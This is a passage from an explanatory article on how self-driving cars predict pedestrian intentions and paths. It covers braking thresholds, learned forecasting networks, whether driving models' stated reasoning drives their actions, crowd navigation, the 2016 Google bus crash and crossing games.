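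The 2% threshold has the lowest total penalty for errors, but the 50% threshold has the highest accuracy and the highest F1 score. F1 is a common measure that combines the share of pedestrians who cross that the model identifies with the share of its crossing predictions that are correct. Ashayer and colleagues chose their threshold mainly to maximise F1, which is normal for comparing models but a poor way to decide when a car should brake.

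The right threshold also depends on speed. If 1 missed crossing in 10 ended in a collision, as it might on a fast road, each missed crossing would carry a penalty of 1,000. The total penalty at the 2% threshold would then be 1,074, higher than if the car braked for everybody. It is sensible to drive more slowly past people at kerbs, because that makes each missed crossing less dangerous.

All this requires probabilities that are accurate on the street. If 30% of the people in the training set crossed but only 2% of people on the street do, the model's probabilities will be far too high. Assuming that crossers and non-crossers each show the same mix of cues in both places, Bayes' rule corrects the model's odds by multiplying them by (0.02 / 0.98) / (0.30 / 0.70), or about 0.048. An output of 0.30 then becomes 2%, so an engineer who applied the 2% threshold to the raw output would get many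 more needless stops than the table suggests.

Published calibration figures need checking too. On the second release of PSI, Ashayer and colleagues report an average gap of 19 percentage points between predicted and actual crossing rates, even after a correction. That would make a 2% threshold meaningless. For the first release, they report a 36-point gap and a mean squared error of 0.093. The gap can't exceed the square root of that error, about 30 points, so the 36-point figure can't be right if they calculated both from the same probabilities.

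### When a pedestrian looks at the car

A pedestrian who looks at a car may have decided to let it pass, or may be checking that there is time to cross first. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that the look alone does not show which. Their predictions became slightly worse when they included a yes-or-no label for whether the person was looking at a shuttle. People watched the shuttles for about 80% of the time they waited before crossing, whether or not the shuttle yielded. On average, they watched for 5.3 of 6.7 seconds when it did not yield and 3.5 of 4.3 seconds when it did.

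Every participant had instructions to reach the other side, so the study can't show whether looking distinguishes people who want to cross from people who don't. Continuous eye direction helped most when the shuttle approached at 45 degrees and least at 90 degrees, the usual angle for someone crossing a street.

A pedestrian's look toward the car is reasonable evidence that she knows it is there, which makes her less likely to step out unaware. But she may still decide to cross, so the car should keep updating its estimate while she stands there. VLM-VPI judges her intent only once per encounter, so if it predicts that she will yield and she then changes her mind, it does not update its prediction.

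### People for whom the cues fail

Children are the group with the most direct evidence, though there isn't much of it. On the PIE clips, VLM-VPI was right for 6 of 8 children, 7 of 8 seniors and all 8 adults. Among people who did not yield in simulation, it missed 3 of 40 children, 3 of 40 seniors and 1 of 40 adults. The pattern is worrying, but the samples are far too small to establish a difference between groups. A test would need about 300 non-yielding people in each group to reliably detect a true difference between miss rates of 7.5% and 2.5%.

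Pu and colleagues try to compensate by having the car start braking 40% farther from children and 20% farther from seniors. In 60 simulated encounters per group, near misses fell from 10 to 4 for children and from 11 to 5 for seniors. The number of misjudged intentions stayed the same. All the simulated pedestrians used CARLA's standard walking behaviour, so the test shows that braking earlier helps, but not that these margins suit real children. The car must also guess the person's age correctly to apply the right margin.

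Wheelchair users don't show the leg movements that many models rely on, and a system that uses body size to judge age might mistake a seated adult for a child. Li and colleagues recruited only people with normal mobility, mostly students. None of the four studies reports results for wheelchair users.

Road workers may stand in the road, face the traffic and step backwards into a lane without wanting to cross. A model can correctly give a worker a low crossing probability, but the car may still hit them if the planner treats that low probability as a sign that the lane will stay clear. The system needs to recognise roadworks separately and slow down regardless of the crossing estimate.

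Cues are harder to see at night. Wu, Dang and colleagues show a case in which dim light made ESIA's scores ambiguous. In another, dense traffic hid a pedestrian, and the model wrongly predicted that he would not cross. PIE is little help for studying bad conditions because it was filmed in clear weather.

They also filmed it only in Toronto. In places where people routinely walk into slow traffic and expect it to go around them, those who want to cross may be much less likely to stand at the kerb and wait for a gap. Pu and colleagues cite earlier work in which crossing classifiers' performance fell by 25% to 40% when researchers used them in another region. *IDD-PeD* (2025) provides recordings from unstructured traffic, which should help engineers test for this.

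Unequal detection can put some people at a disadvantage before an intention model runs. Uber's software in Tempe never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, so a model that examined only pedestrians would not have considered her. Smaller differences in detection also matter, because ESIA needs to track a person through 16 consecutive frames. If a detector finds people in one group in 99% of frames and people in another in 95%, and its failures are independent, it will find a person in all 16 frames 85% of the time for the first group and 44% for the second. The actual difference would not be exactly this, because real failures cluster in consecutive frames and trackers can bridge short gaps.

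None of the four studies compares detection rates between groups. Pu and colleagues point out that large driving datasets, including Waymo's, have no age labels, so a developer would have to add them before using the recordings to check whether a detector misses children more often than adults. The check has to count everyone who was on the street, because an accuracy figure for the intention model leaves out the people the detector missed.

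## Predicting paths with networks trained on driving data

Crossing-intention models give the planner the probability that a person will cross, while forecasting networks predict where the person will be at each moment. Engineers train these networks on recorded traffic, using where people went next as the correct answer, so they don't need onlookers to judge people's intentions or a list of possible goals.

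### From tracks to weighted paths

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe a typical network, built at Waymo. It takes three kinds of input:

- tracks, which give the position, heading, velocity and box size of each nearby road user over the past five seconds
- a map, in the form of short line segments with a type and direction
- the positions and recent states of traffic lights, with a confidence for each reading

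It uses these to predict the next 11 seconds. The first half of the network, the encoder, converts every track, line segment and light into a list of numbers. It compares the lists, calculates how much weight each should have, and updates them accordingly. After several rounds, the numbers for the woman at the kerb can also reflect the van approaching her and the red light that will stop it. Training sets the weights, so no engineer has to specify that vans and lights matter to pedestrians.

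The second half, the decoder, generates possible future paths. Baniodeh and colleagues draw 64 and group similar ones into 12 representative paths, each with a probability.

These inputs omit posture and head direction, visual cues that crossing-intention models use. The network therefore represents the woman only as a stationary box beside a road.

### Scoring a forecast

Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over the forecast. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last moment only. Suppose the woman waits for one second and then crosses at 1.5 metres per second, so that after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds she is 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5 metres into the road. The network predicted three paths:

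| Predicted path | Probability | Metres into the road after 1, 2, 3 and 4 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the kerb | 80% | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.25 m | 4.5 m |
| Walks at once | 15% | 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6 | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Runs at once | 5% | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 5.25 m | 7.5 m |

Benchmarks usually report minADE and minFDE, which count only the path with the smallest error. Both are 1.5 metres here. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path ends within a set distance of the true position. That distance is commonly 2 metres, so this case is not a miss.

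These scores ignore the probabilities, as does the best-of-20 test of *LOKI*, so swapping the 80% and the 15% would not change any of them. Baniodeh and colleagues also use a version of ADE that weights each path by its probability. In the example, the swap lowers this weighted ADE from 2.3 to 1.8 metres. A better score on any of these measures may not mean safer driving.

### Where the objective enters

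An older network from Waymo and Google Research, *TNT* (2020), predicts end points first. For a pedestrian, it lays a grid around her and gives each grid point a probability of being close to her position at the end of the forecast. It then predicts one path to each of the likeliest points, scores the complete paths and discards near-duplicates. In simplified form:

P(path) = the sum over all targets of P(target) × P(path | target)

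A target in *TNT* is a position at a fixed time, which may not be the person's goal. On the pedestrian test set, that time was three seconds ahead, when a woman who has just left the kerb will probably be in the middle of the road. An engineer can still add up the probabilities of the targets in the roadway to estimate how likely she is to be there at that time.

The test set covered about 12,000 pedestrians near crosswalks and intersections. The final error was 0.32 metres, compared with 0.43 for MultiPath, an earlier network that chose among standard path shapes. The paper's comparison table labels these scores best of three, but another table labels the same figures best of six. The researchers also found that a plain grid of targets worked much better for pedestrians than targets from the map. That result favours learned prediction, because a grid doesn't require anyone to guess where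 people are heading.

MotionLM dropped the targets. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, treated movement the way a language model treats text. Every half second, the network chooses a "motion token" for each road user from a vocabulary of 169, made up of 13 possible values in each of two directions. The next choice depends on everything the network has already chosen:

P(future | scene) = the product over time steps of P(everyone's next move | all earlier moves, scene)

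An eight-second forecast for two road users is therefore a sequence of 32 tokens. Generating both road users' tokens together matters when they respond to each other. Suppose a pedestrian and a cyclist reach the same spot, and each goes first in half of the recorded cases. Separate forecasts give each a 50% chance of going first. If the planner multiplies these probabilities, it gets a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that both wait, neither of which happened in the recordings. A joint forecast can assign 50% to each outcome that did happen. When Seff and colleagues published the model, it ranked first on Waymo's public benchmark for interacting road users.

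MotionLM represents a pedestrian's goal only implicitly, through the probabilities it assigns to her next moves. To estimate the probability it gives to her crossing, an engineer has to generate many possible futures and count those in which she enters the road.

### What scale has bought

Baniodeh and colleagues studied how MotionLM's basic design performs as the model grows. They trained 84 models, ranging from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Prediction loss fell steadily as training computation increased, for pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles. According to their fitted curves, the best way to use ten times as much computation is to make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on 2.8 times as many examples.

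For the same amount of training computation, the best forecasting models were also about 50 times smaller than the best language models. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of data to cover less common behaviour. Small models are convenient in a car because the software has to respond quickly.

The improvement carried over to driving in simulation. After brief extra training to follow a route, larger models failed in fewer 30-second scenarios. Some of the simulated traffic in these scenarios could react to the car. This is useful evidence because earlier studies often found that better forecasts did not lead to better driving. But failure meant colliding or making much more or less progress than the human driver had, so a model that stopped for someone at a kerb could fail because the recorded driver had carried on.

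The researchers also warn that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish a law for the distance errors. Their loss curve flattens towards a minimum, which might reflect the real unpredictability of traffic or might come from limited data and the narrow set of inputs.

### What Waymo uses now

Waymo has since moved to a broader design. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a foundation model, a large general model that the company adapts for driving, simulation and evaluation. One encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data. Waymo uses a second, a vision-language model trained on images and text, for unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a "World Decoder", which predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's own trajectory. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, then smaller "student" models that imitate them and are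 fast enough to run in the car.

Waymo's engineers train the whole model together, and its parts exchange learned numbers as well as readable objects. In principle, this removes the bottleneck in the 2025 scaling study and lets the forecast use a pedestrian's glance. Waymo has not published pedestrian forecasting errors for this system, so outsiders can't measure the benefit. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that this kind of model controls Waymo's commercial fleet, and that an earlier Waymo design, EMMA, was only a research prototype.

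Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for fewer, larger models that let data decide what is relevant "rather than brittle human priors". It also warns that a pure end-to-end network can fail in ways that are hard to understand, so a separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. That layer can easily reject a path through a parked car, but to reject a path past the woman at the kerb, it needs some assumption about where she will go. In the 2025 description, the World Decoder also supplies signals for this check. If those signals include its forecast of her movement, the check could repeat any mistake in that forecast.

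### Bringing plans and rewards back

Some recent work puts explicit structure back into the forecast. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition*, assume that people first plan a path around what they expect others to do, then make small adjustments as they go. Their system, INTraJ, predicts a planned path and also makes an ordinary forecast from all the information. The final forecast is:

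planned path + α × (ordinary forecast − planned path)

For each moment, the network learns α, the weight given to the ordinary forecast, and the plan gets the remaining weight. If the plan puts a pedestrian 4 metres into the road, the ordinary forecast puts her at 3 metres, and α is 0.6, the combined forecast is 3.4 metres.

Chen and colleagues tested INTraJ on standard driving and pedestrian datasets. On a crowded university scene, it reduced the final error of the method it was built on from 0.41 to 0.34 metres, counting only the best of 20 predictions. It made no difference on two other pedestrian scenes. Engineers can inspect the planned path, but the network generates it to improve the forecast, and the researchers did not ask the pedestrians what they had planned.

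Rewards have also returned, but mostly to train the car's driving rather than to model what pedestrians value. Waymo uses ordinary reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards based on how well the car drives. A car trained this way could learn to leave more room at bus stops without estimating why people stand there.

### Looking for a forecast inside the network

A network that goes straight from its inputs to an action may not produce a separate forecast that can be inspected. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such a forecast inside networks that control a simulated car. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover other vehicles' future positions from the networks' internal numbers.

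The probes found such information, and more training data helped the networks ignore distant vehicles. Before collisions, however, the vehicle that mattered stood out clearly only in the last second (ten time steps). That is barely enough time for a hard stop at 25 mph and too little at 45 mph. Since this part of the study covered only episodes that ended in a collision, it can't show how often the networks anticipated danger in time and avoided it.

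Jeon and colleagues then altered the internal forecast for another vehicle, for example to make it overlap with the car's path. The car's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a network trained by imitation, 37 of 58 for one trained by reinforcement learning, and 40 of 64 for a third design. So the internal forecasts affect planning, but not reliably. They measured the plan with another probe and did not drive the altered plans in simulation. They studied only vehicles, so it's unclear whether these results hold for pedestrians.

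### How learned forecasts fail

The oldest problem is that a network can average different outcomes into one prediction. Suppose 100 recordings each show a person at a kerb, and all 100 look identical to the network. Three seconds later, 90 of the people are still there and 10 are 4 metres into the road. A network that outputs a single position and minimises the average squared error will predict 0.4 metres into the road, where nobody was. If it minimises the average distance error instead, it will predict that each person stays at the kerb, and the forecast will omit the possibility of crossing.

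Predicting several paths solves this only if the paths differ. In a test of *TNT* on vehicles, all 50 candidate end points were more than 2 metres from the true one in 2.7% of cases. With only six end points from the first stage, this miss rate rose to 21.6%, probably because several of the six were close together. Scoring complete paths and discarding near-duplicates reduced it to 9.3%. Networks can also learn to collapse several possible futures into one, so that every sampled path follows the most common behaviour and there are no alternatives to select.

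Sampling can miss rare behaviour even when the network's probabilities are right. Suppose the network correctly gives the woman a 2% chance of stepping out, the level at which braking became worthwhile in the earlier example. The chance that none of 64 independent samples shows her stepping out is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%. With 1,024 samples, the largest number that Baniodeh and colleagues tried, the chance is negligible, but the extra samples take more computation. Even if one sample shows her crossing, the program can drop it when reducing the samples to a few representative paths.

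Choosing a plan can discard a rare response in the same way. In their driving simulations, Baniodeh and colleagues generated 128 plans for the car and picked the one closest on average to all the others, with an adjustment for progress. If only 10% of the plans brake for a pedestrian, this rule will normally pick one that doesn't. This was a research set-up, and Waymo doesn't describe its fleet as working this way.

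A forecaster that receives tracks depends on the tracker. Baniodeh and colleagues found that their own car's movement was easier to predict than other vehicles', and note that its recorded path has no perception noise. If the tracker discards a pedestrian's history, as Uber's did in Tempe, the network's input looks as if the pedestrian had just appeared in the road. Training on the tracker's real output, including its mistakes, should teach the network to handle common errors but probably not rare ones.

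### Driving models that give reasons

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, generates text about the scene and outputs a path or control command for the car. Before slowing the car, it might generate "the pedestrian on the right is waiting to cross". Such text appears to restore the readable statement of intention that MotionLM lacks.

*GRAVA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to tie such sentences to physical facts. Its 8-billion-parameter model marks each relevant object's place in the image, gives details such as its distance and motion, and generates text on how the object limits the car. The model then chooses a manoeuvre and its settings, which a fixed formula converts into a path. GRAVA scored 90.48 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded driving in which other traffic does not react to the car. In a separate test on unusual situations, the full reasoning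 raised the driving score by 20.5% over a version that output only actions, and raised a measure of whether the car responded properly to the key object by 19.3%. Outsiders can't check those gains because the test set is internal.

The training explanations are plausible, but nobody confirmed them with the drivers, which affects any claim about intentions. The annotation program starts with what the driver did and works backwards to the objects that could account for it. If a driver slowed for a pothole near a pedestrian, the program could easily record the pedestrian as the reason. The onlookers' labels in PIE are also plausible, but nobody confirmed them with the people they describe.

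Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial judgement to use alone. It uses them for hints about situations such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, while faster components control the car. In its conference slides, Waymo lists written rationales, forecasts and driving actions as outputs of the foundation model, but does not claim that the rationales determine the actions.

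### Does the stated intention drive the action?

A network can correctly describe a pedestrian and slow the car without the description causing the slowing, since it may have generated both from the same image. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. In their human evaluation of a leading driving model, better reasoning did not consistently go with better paths. Further training made the reasoning 4% and 18% more faithful than two other training methods did, so training can strengthen the link between reasoning and decisions, at least modestly.

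Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that the text can affect what the model does. When they replaced poor reasoning in GRAVA with better reasoning, the model chose different actions and its paths improved substantially. But the better text may also have contained more accurate positions and distances, so although the experiment shows that GRAVA uses its text, it doesn't show that the words "waiting to cross" make it slow down.

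Results across other models are less encouraging. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones on 7,285 questions about what was affecting the car, what could affect it and what was irrelevant. A typical example of something that could affect the car is a pedestrian beside a crosswalk, who might step out. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing, which would get about 46% on this mix of two-option and four-option questions. The driving models were between 2 and 34 percentage points less accurate than general-purpose models built on the same language component, so learning to drive seems to have weakened their understanding of the scene.

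Chembu and colleagues also asked the models to predict the car's path under changed conditions, such as a light being red instead of green. Most models either over-reacted or kept roughly to the path for the original scene. Models that answered the questions better did not predict these paths better, but this is limited evidence because, with only 13 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant. The reference paths were also synthetic, since nobody can record what a driver would have done in a scene that never happened. The failure to adjust the path is more worrying than the missing correlation, because a model that correctly answers that a pedestrian stepping out would require braking, but leaves its path unchanged when told that she has stepped out, is not using its answer to drive.

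A convincing test has to change both the model's stated reasoning and the scene. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a test that does both. One part changes the reasoning and measures the effect on the path. The other removes from the image the object that the reasoning named, then has the model generate the text and path again. An engineer could change "waiting for a bus" to "about to cross" in the reasoning about the woman at the kerb, while keeping every distance the same. If the path doesn't change, the stated intention had no effect in that scene. The engineer could also remove her from the image. If the model still mentions her, the mention didn't come from seeing her.

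Investigators shouldn't treat a particular model's sentences as a record of why the car acted until that model passes such tests. A modular system avoids this problem by design. In the VLM-VPI system, the program passes the predicted intention to the braking controller, so the prediction, right or wrong, affects what the car does.

### Learned forecasts or explicit goals

There are strong reasons to use learned forecasting in ordinary traffic. The networks improve with data, which large fleets collect every day, and they can represent interactions that would be tedious to write as rules. They can also learn from other people's driving. Baniodeh and colleagues estimate that ten miles of observing other road users are as useful for training as two or three miles of demonstrations by the car's own driver. A network can also predict that someone will walk to the door of a parked car, even if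 no engineer has written a rule about car doors.

Omissions are easier to find in a system with explicit goals. Investigators of the Tempe crash could name the missing goal because Uber's software had a fixed list of goals. A forecasting network has no such list. It may give midblock crossings almost no probability on some streets, and engineers will discover this only if they test those streets. More data of the same kind may not reveal the gap, because most of the added examples are of people standing still.

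Engineers can combine the network's forecast with one from a simple goal-based model that always includes crossing. Suppose the network gets 95% of the weight and the goal-based model gets 5%. If the network gives the woman no chance of crossing and the goal-based model gives her 40%, the combined probability is 2%, enough to reach the braking threshold in the earlier example. Combining the forecasts also makes the car stop needlessly more often. The right weight depends on how often the network fails to predict a crossing. Engineers can estimate that only from recordings of crossings that they did not use to train it.

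## Planning around people who react to the car

Even a good forecast usually gives the planner a single probability that a pedestrian at the kerb will step out, although that probability depends partly on what the car does next. Suppose she would cross in 90% of cases if the car slowed, but in only 1% if it kept its speed. If drivers in the training recordings slowed half the time, a network that ignores the car's next move will learn the average, 45.5%, which is too low if the car slows and too high if it doesn't. A planner that uses this figure will stop for her every time. She will then usually cross, and in the log it will look as if she would have crossed whatever the car did.

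Engineers have traditionally designed self-driving cars to predict where others will go, then plan a path that stays out of their way. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, accept that this is physically safe but argue that it makes a car's driving defensive and hard for others to understand. Predicting first can also be dangerous if the car predicts that another driver will give way and that driver doesn't plan to.

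### The frozen-robot problem

A robot may meet four people walking towards it side by side and filling a corridor. If its software predicts that each will keep going straight, every path forward looks blocked, so the robot stops or makes a pointless detour. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call this the freezing robot problem. People rarely get stuck this way, because each moves over a little and a gap opens.

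Many researchers had blamed uncertainty when robots froze in crowds. A filter that assumes constant velocity becomes less certain the further ahead it predicts, until it predicts that people could be anywhere on the floor. More accurate forecasts would help with that, but Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect ones would not be enough. If the robot knows everyone's path in advance and treats those paths as fixed, it has to find a route through whatever space is left. Each additional person leaves less space, so the best route gets worse until no acceptable route remains. These forecasts are "perfect" only if people do not react to the robot, and that assumption causes the freezing.

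The obvious correction is to predict what people will do given the robot's path. Trautman rejects the version in which everyone gives way to the robot, because a robot that expected this would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. He instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts everybody's movement together:

P(all paths, including the robot's) = (1 / Z) × (the product of each path's own probability) × (the product of the spacing factors)

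spacing factor = 1 − α × exp(−d² / (2h²))

The model uses one spacing factor for each pair of people, or person and robot, at each moment. Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets how much room they need, α sets how strongly the model penalises closeness, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. With α = 0.99 and *h* = 0.5 metres, the factor is 0.01 if two people are in the same spot, 0.40 at half a metre apart and 0.87 at one metre. The model therefore almost rules out collisions but allows combinations in which both sides move over slightly. The robot follows its own part of the most probable combination.

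The robot updates each path's own probability as new measurements arrive. If a man walks straight on without making room, the combinations of paths in which he steps aside become less likely, and the robot goes round him.

Trautman tested several planners over 488 runs in a crowded dining hall at Caltech. Trautman and Patel report in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory* that the planner assuming no cooperation was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs. The joint model was unsafe in 28% of its 89 runs, and a version that also inferred people's goals was unsafe in 19% of its 108 runs.

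The comparison makes the joint model look better than it should, because the planner without cooperation did more of its runs in dense crowds. Judging by its results at each density, the version with goals would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs if it had faced the same mix of densities, which is still half the other planner's rate. The version with goals was unsafe in all five of its runs in the two densest categories, which is hard to reconcile with the thesis's claim that it performed about as well as human operators in crowds of nearly one person per square metre.

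*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) extends the idea to milder cases, in which a robot keeps moving but is too aggressive or much too cautious, such as a self-driving car creeping across an intersection. It cites one experiment in which performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, although in another study robots did not freeze until the density reached 0.55.

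A robot can freeze even when it meets only one person. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (2024) compares planners as a robot and a person approach each other head-on. With a conservative planner that assumed constant velocity, the robot froze almost at once and the person had to do most of the avoiding. With another, which did not assume the person would cooperate, the robot turned sharply. With a third, both moved aside, but the robot's movement was so hard to interpret that the person swayed back and forth before passing.

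These results support modelling people's reactions, but a robot at walking pace can wait to see whether someone will step aside, while a car has to find out earlier because it needs room to stop.

### The Google car and the bus

On 14 February 2016, a self-driving Lexus hit a public bus in Mountain View, California, after its software predicted that the bus would give way. The car belonged to Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo later that year. It was the first crash in which Google acknowledged that its car had made a mistake, according to Pritchard (2016), in *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus*.

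Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016) gives the company's account of a collision between a Google self-driving car and a bus. The car was preparing to turn right from El Camino Real, where the right-hand lane is wide enough for two lines of traffic. A few weeks earlier, Google had begun teaching its cars to keep to the right-hand edge of such lanes before turning, as human drivers do, so that traffic could pass on the left. This time sandbags around a storm drain blocked the way. The car stopped, waited for some vehicles to pass, then began angling back towards the centre of the lane at about 2 mph. It struck the side of the bus, which was travelling at 15 mph.

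The software had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver, who had been watching the bus in the mirror, also expected it to yield and did not intervene. Google suggested that the bus driver had assumed the car would stay put. It called the crash the kind of misunderstanding that human drivers have every day, but accepted "some responsibility" because there would have been no collision if its car had not moved.

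Neither the test driver nor the 16 people on the bus were hurt. Pritchard reports that the impact crumpled the front left of the Lexus, flattened a tyre and tore off a radar unit, which lodged in the bus's doors. Damage to the bus came to between $2,000 and $3,000. The transit agency concluded from the video that its driver was not responsible.

The video also shows how much the car's plan depended on the bus slowing down. The gap between the bus and the vehicle in front was not much more than a car's length. If it was 6 metres, it would have passed any given point in 0.9 seconds at 15 mph. A car moving at 2 mph travels 0.8 metres in that time, so the Lexus could not have merged unless the bus driver widened the gap.

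Google reviewed the crash and thousands of variations in simulation, then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. Lowering the prior for one class of vehicle was sensible, but the car also needs to respond to evidence that a particular driver is not yielding. Suppose the prior probability that the bus will yield is 0.9. In each half-second, a driver who intends to yield has an 80% chance of slowing noticeably, and one who doesn't has a 5% chance. If the bus doesn't slow, the probability that it will yield falls to 0.65 after half a second and 0.29 after a full second. Even with too high a prior, the car could have waited a second and then stayed where it was. Google's account does not explain how the software revised its prediction as the bus kept coming.

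The crash is the opposite of the frozen-robot problem, because the software relied on cooperation it did not get. Similar misjudgements of other vehicles have since led to recalls.

### Planning through another driver's response

A planner can consider how another driver would respond to each of the car's options before choosing one. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, do this with an estimate of the driver's reward function, which they obtain by inverse reinforcement learning. The program solves one optimisation problem inside another:

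- For each plan the car could follow, find the response that scores highest on the driver's reward function.
- Choose the plan that scores highest on the car's own reward function, assuming that response.

In a lane change, a car whose planner treats the other driver as a moving obstacle merges behind, but if the planner considers the driver's response, the car can merge in front because the planner predicts that the driver will brake. The same calculation also made the car back up slightly at an intersection to get a human driver to go first. This looks like deliberate signalling, although nobody had programmed the car to signal.

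In a user study, Sadigh and colleagues found that the car could change how people drove in the ways it had planned. This doesn't necessarily make the car safe, because the method assumes that the driver notices the car, understands what it is doing and responds in their own best interest. A driver looking at a phone may do none of these things. If the car cuts in and the driver doesn't respond as planned, Trautman's objection to robots that rely on everyone giving way applies to the car.

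The researchers address part of this problem in related work, where the car can act to learn about the driver. Sadigh and colleagues add a term to the car's reward for how much an action reduces uncertainty about the driver's internal state:

reward = uncertainty before − uncertainty after + λ × (reward for reaching the car's goal)

The larger λ is, the more weight progress gets relative to learning. To learn, the car might edge towards the next lane and see whether the driver there slows. This test is useful if the car can still move back safely, but it imposes a small risk on someone who has not agreed to take part.

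Schwarting and colleagues, in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), instead estimate how selfish or cooperative a driver is. They use a measure from social psychology called social value orientation, which is an angle φ that sets how much weight a person gives to someone else's outcome:

driver's score = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward

At 0° the driver considers only their own reward, and at 45° they weigh their own and the other car's equally. Suppose the driver loses 2 points by letting a car merge, and the other car gains 5. A driver at 0° values the merge at −2 and keeps the gap closed. A driver at 45° values it at 0.71 × (−2 + 5), or about 2.1, and opens the gap. The driver switches from blocking the merge to allowing it at about 22°.

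The system infers the angle from how the driver has moved so far, then predicts how both vehicles will respond to each other. Schwarting and colleagues report that including the angle reduced errors in predicted paths by 25%. As with other inferred rewards, however, the system can misread a driver's mistake as a preference. If the planner treats a driver who hasn't seen the car as selfish, it will wrongly assume that the driver is paying attention.

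### A crossing game

Game theory is a compact way to work out who should go first. In the table, a pedestrian and a car reach the same point, and each can go or wait. As in the earlier braking example, the car's penalty is 1 for a needless stop and averages 50 if both go, because 1 such case in 200 ends in a collision. The pedestrian's penalties are similar, to keep the example simple.

| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian waits |
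|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | Car 50, pedestrian 50 | Car 0, pedestrian 1 |
| **Car waits** | Car 1, pedestrian 0 | Car 2, pedestrian 2 |

There are two stable outcomes, called Nash equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing its move alone. In one, the car goes and the pedestrian waits. In the other, the pedestrian goes and the car waits. There is also an equilibrium in which each side chooses at random and goes about 4% of the time, so both wait in 92% of attempts.

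The costs alone don't determine which of these outcomes will happen. A crosswalk or traffic signal usually does, but elsewhere the car has to estimate the pedestrian's resolve, the probability that she will walk even if the car keeps coming. If the car waits, she goes 90% of the time, as in the opening example, so the average cost of waiting is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. The average cost of going is 50 × her resolve. The car should therefore go only if her resolve is below 1.1 / 50, or 2.2%.

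| Estimated resolve | True resolve | Car's move | Average cost to the car | Both go, per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | Goes | 0.5 | 10 |
| 1% | 10% | Goes | 5.0 | 100 |
| 10% | 1% | Waits | 1.1 | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | Waits | 1.1 | 0 |

If the car overestimates a pedestrian's resolve, it loses 0.6 points by waiting when it could have gone. If it underestimates it, the car loses 3.9 points and hits one pedestrian in every 2,000 encounters instead of one in 20,000. The estimate is most likely to be wrong for people who are unlike those in the recordings, such as a child running after a ball or a man who hasn't heard an electric car approaching, neither of whom is deciding what to do based on the car.

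A real car can also slow down to observe the pedestrian for longer. But slowing affects her decision too, because it looks like an offer to let her cross. If the car speeds up again because she hesitated, it may do so just as she starts to cross.

### Who should give way

In the game, a pedestrian who is certain the car will stop should always cross. Human drivers discourage this partly by being unpredictable, since pedestrians can't be sure that a particular driver is watching. A large fleet of cautious cars running the same software is much more predictable, and once people learn how one car responds, they know how the others will.

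In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Millard-Ball uses a model to suggest that pedestrians will be able to walk in front of self-driving cars with impunity, because the cars will avoid risk. This could slow the cars so much in cities that fewer people want to use them. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites warnings in earlier work that cautious cars may invite "minor bullying" by pedestrians.

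The delays could add up quickly. A car takes about 90 seconds to drive a kilometre at 25 mph. If 12 people step out and each delay it by 5 seconds, the trip takes about 150 seconds. Whether that is a problem depends on what the street is for. Millard-Ball also expects that cars that reliably stop could encourage more pedestrian-friendly neighbourhoods. A pedestrian who steps onto a crosswalk where she has priority isn't exploiting the car, even if she does so because she knows it will stop.

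The argument for having the car keep going is that people usually wait when it does, and a car that never goes first will hold up everyone behind it. But if the car correctly predicts that a pedestrian will wait, its passengers save a few seconds, while if it is wrong, the pedestrian takes nearly all the physical risk. She also has no say in how low the car's estimate of her resolve must be before it keeps going.

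Driving on without slowing can also distort the evidence. If cars seldom slow, pedestrians will usually wait to avoid being hit, and the recordings will show them yielding. An engineer who trains the next version on those recordings could easily conclude that the pedestrians were happy to yield.

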